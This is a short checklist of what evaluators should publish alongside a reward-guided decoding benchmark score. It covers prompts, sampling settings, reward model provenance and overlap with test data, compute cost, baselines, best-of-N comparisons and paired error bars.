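A guided score is much easier to interpret and compare if the evaluator publishes the following with it:

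- The full prompt, including any template or worked examples, and the rule that extracts the answer.
- The sampling settings: temperature, token limit, stopping rule, guidance strength, number of rounds and random seeds. The evaluator should also say which questions they used to choose these settings, and keep those questions out of the test.
- The reward model's name and version, what data its developers trained it on, and whether that data overlaps with the benchmark. If unit tests supply the reward, readers need to know whether the same tests mark the final program.
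- The number of responses generated and scored for each question, and the total number of tokens. Times in seconds are useful too, but they depend on the hardware and software.
- The valid response rate with and without guidance, and the accuracy among valid responses.
- Direct and few-shot baselines, run with the same code. A low-temperature baseline is also worth including, since it takes no extra compute.
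- Best-of-N at equal cost, ranked by the same reward model. For EBD's default settings, N would be about ten.
- Error bars on the gains as well as the scores, calculated from paired results and several seeds, with the result for each question available to download. If the aim is to rank base models, the evaluator should repeat the ranking with at least one unrelated reward model.
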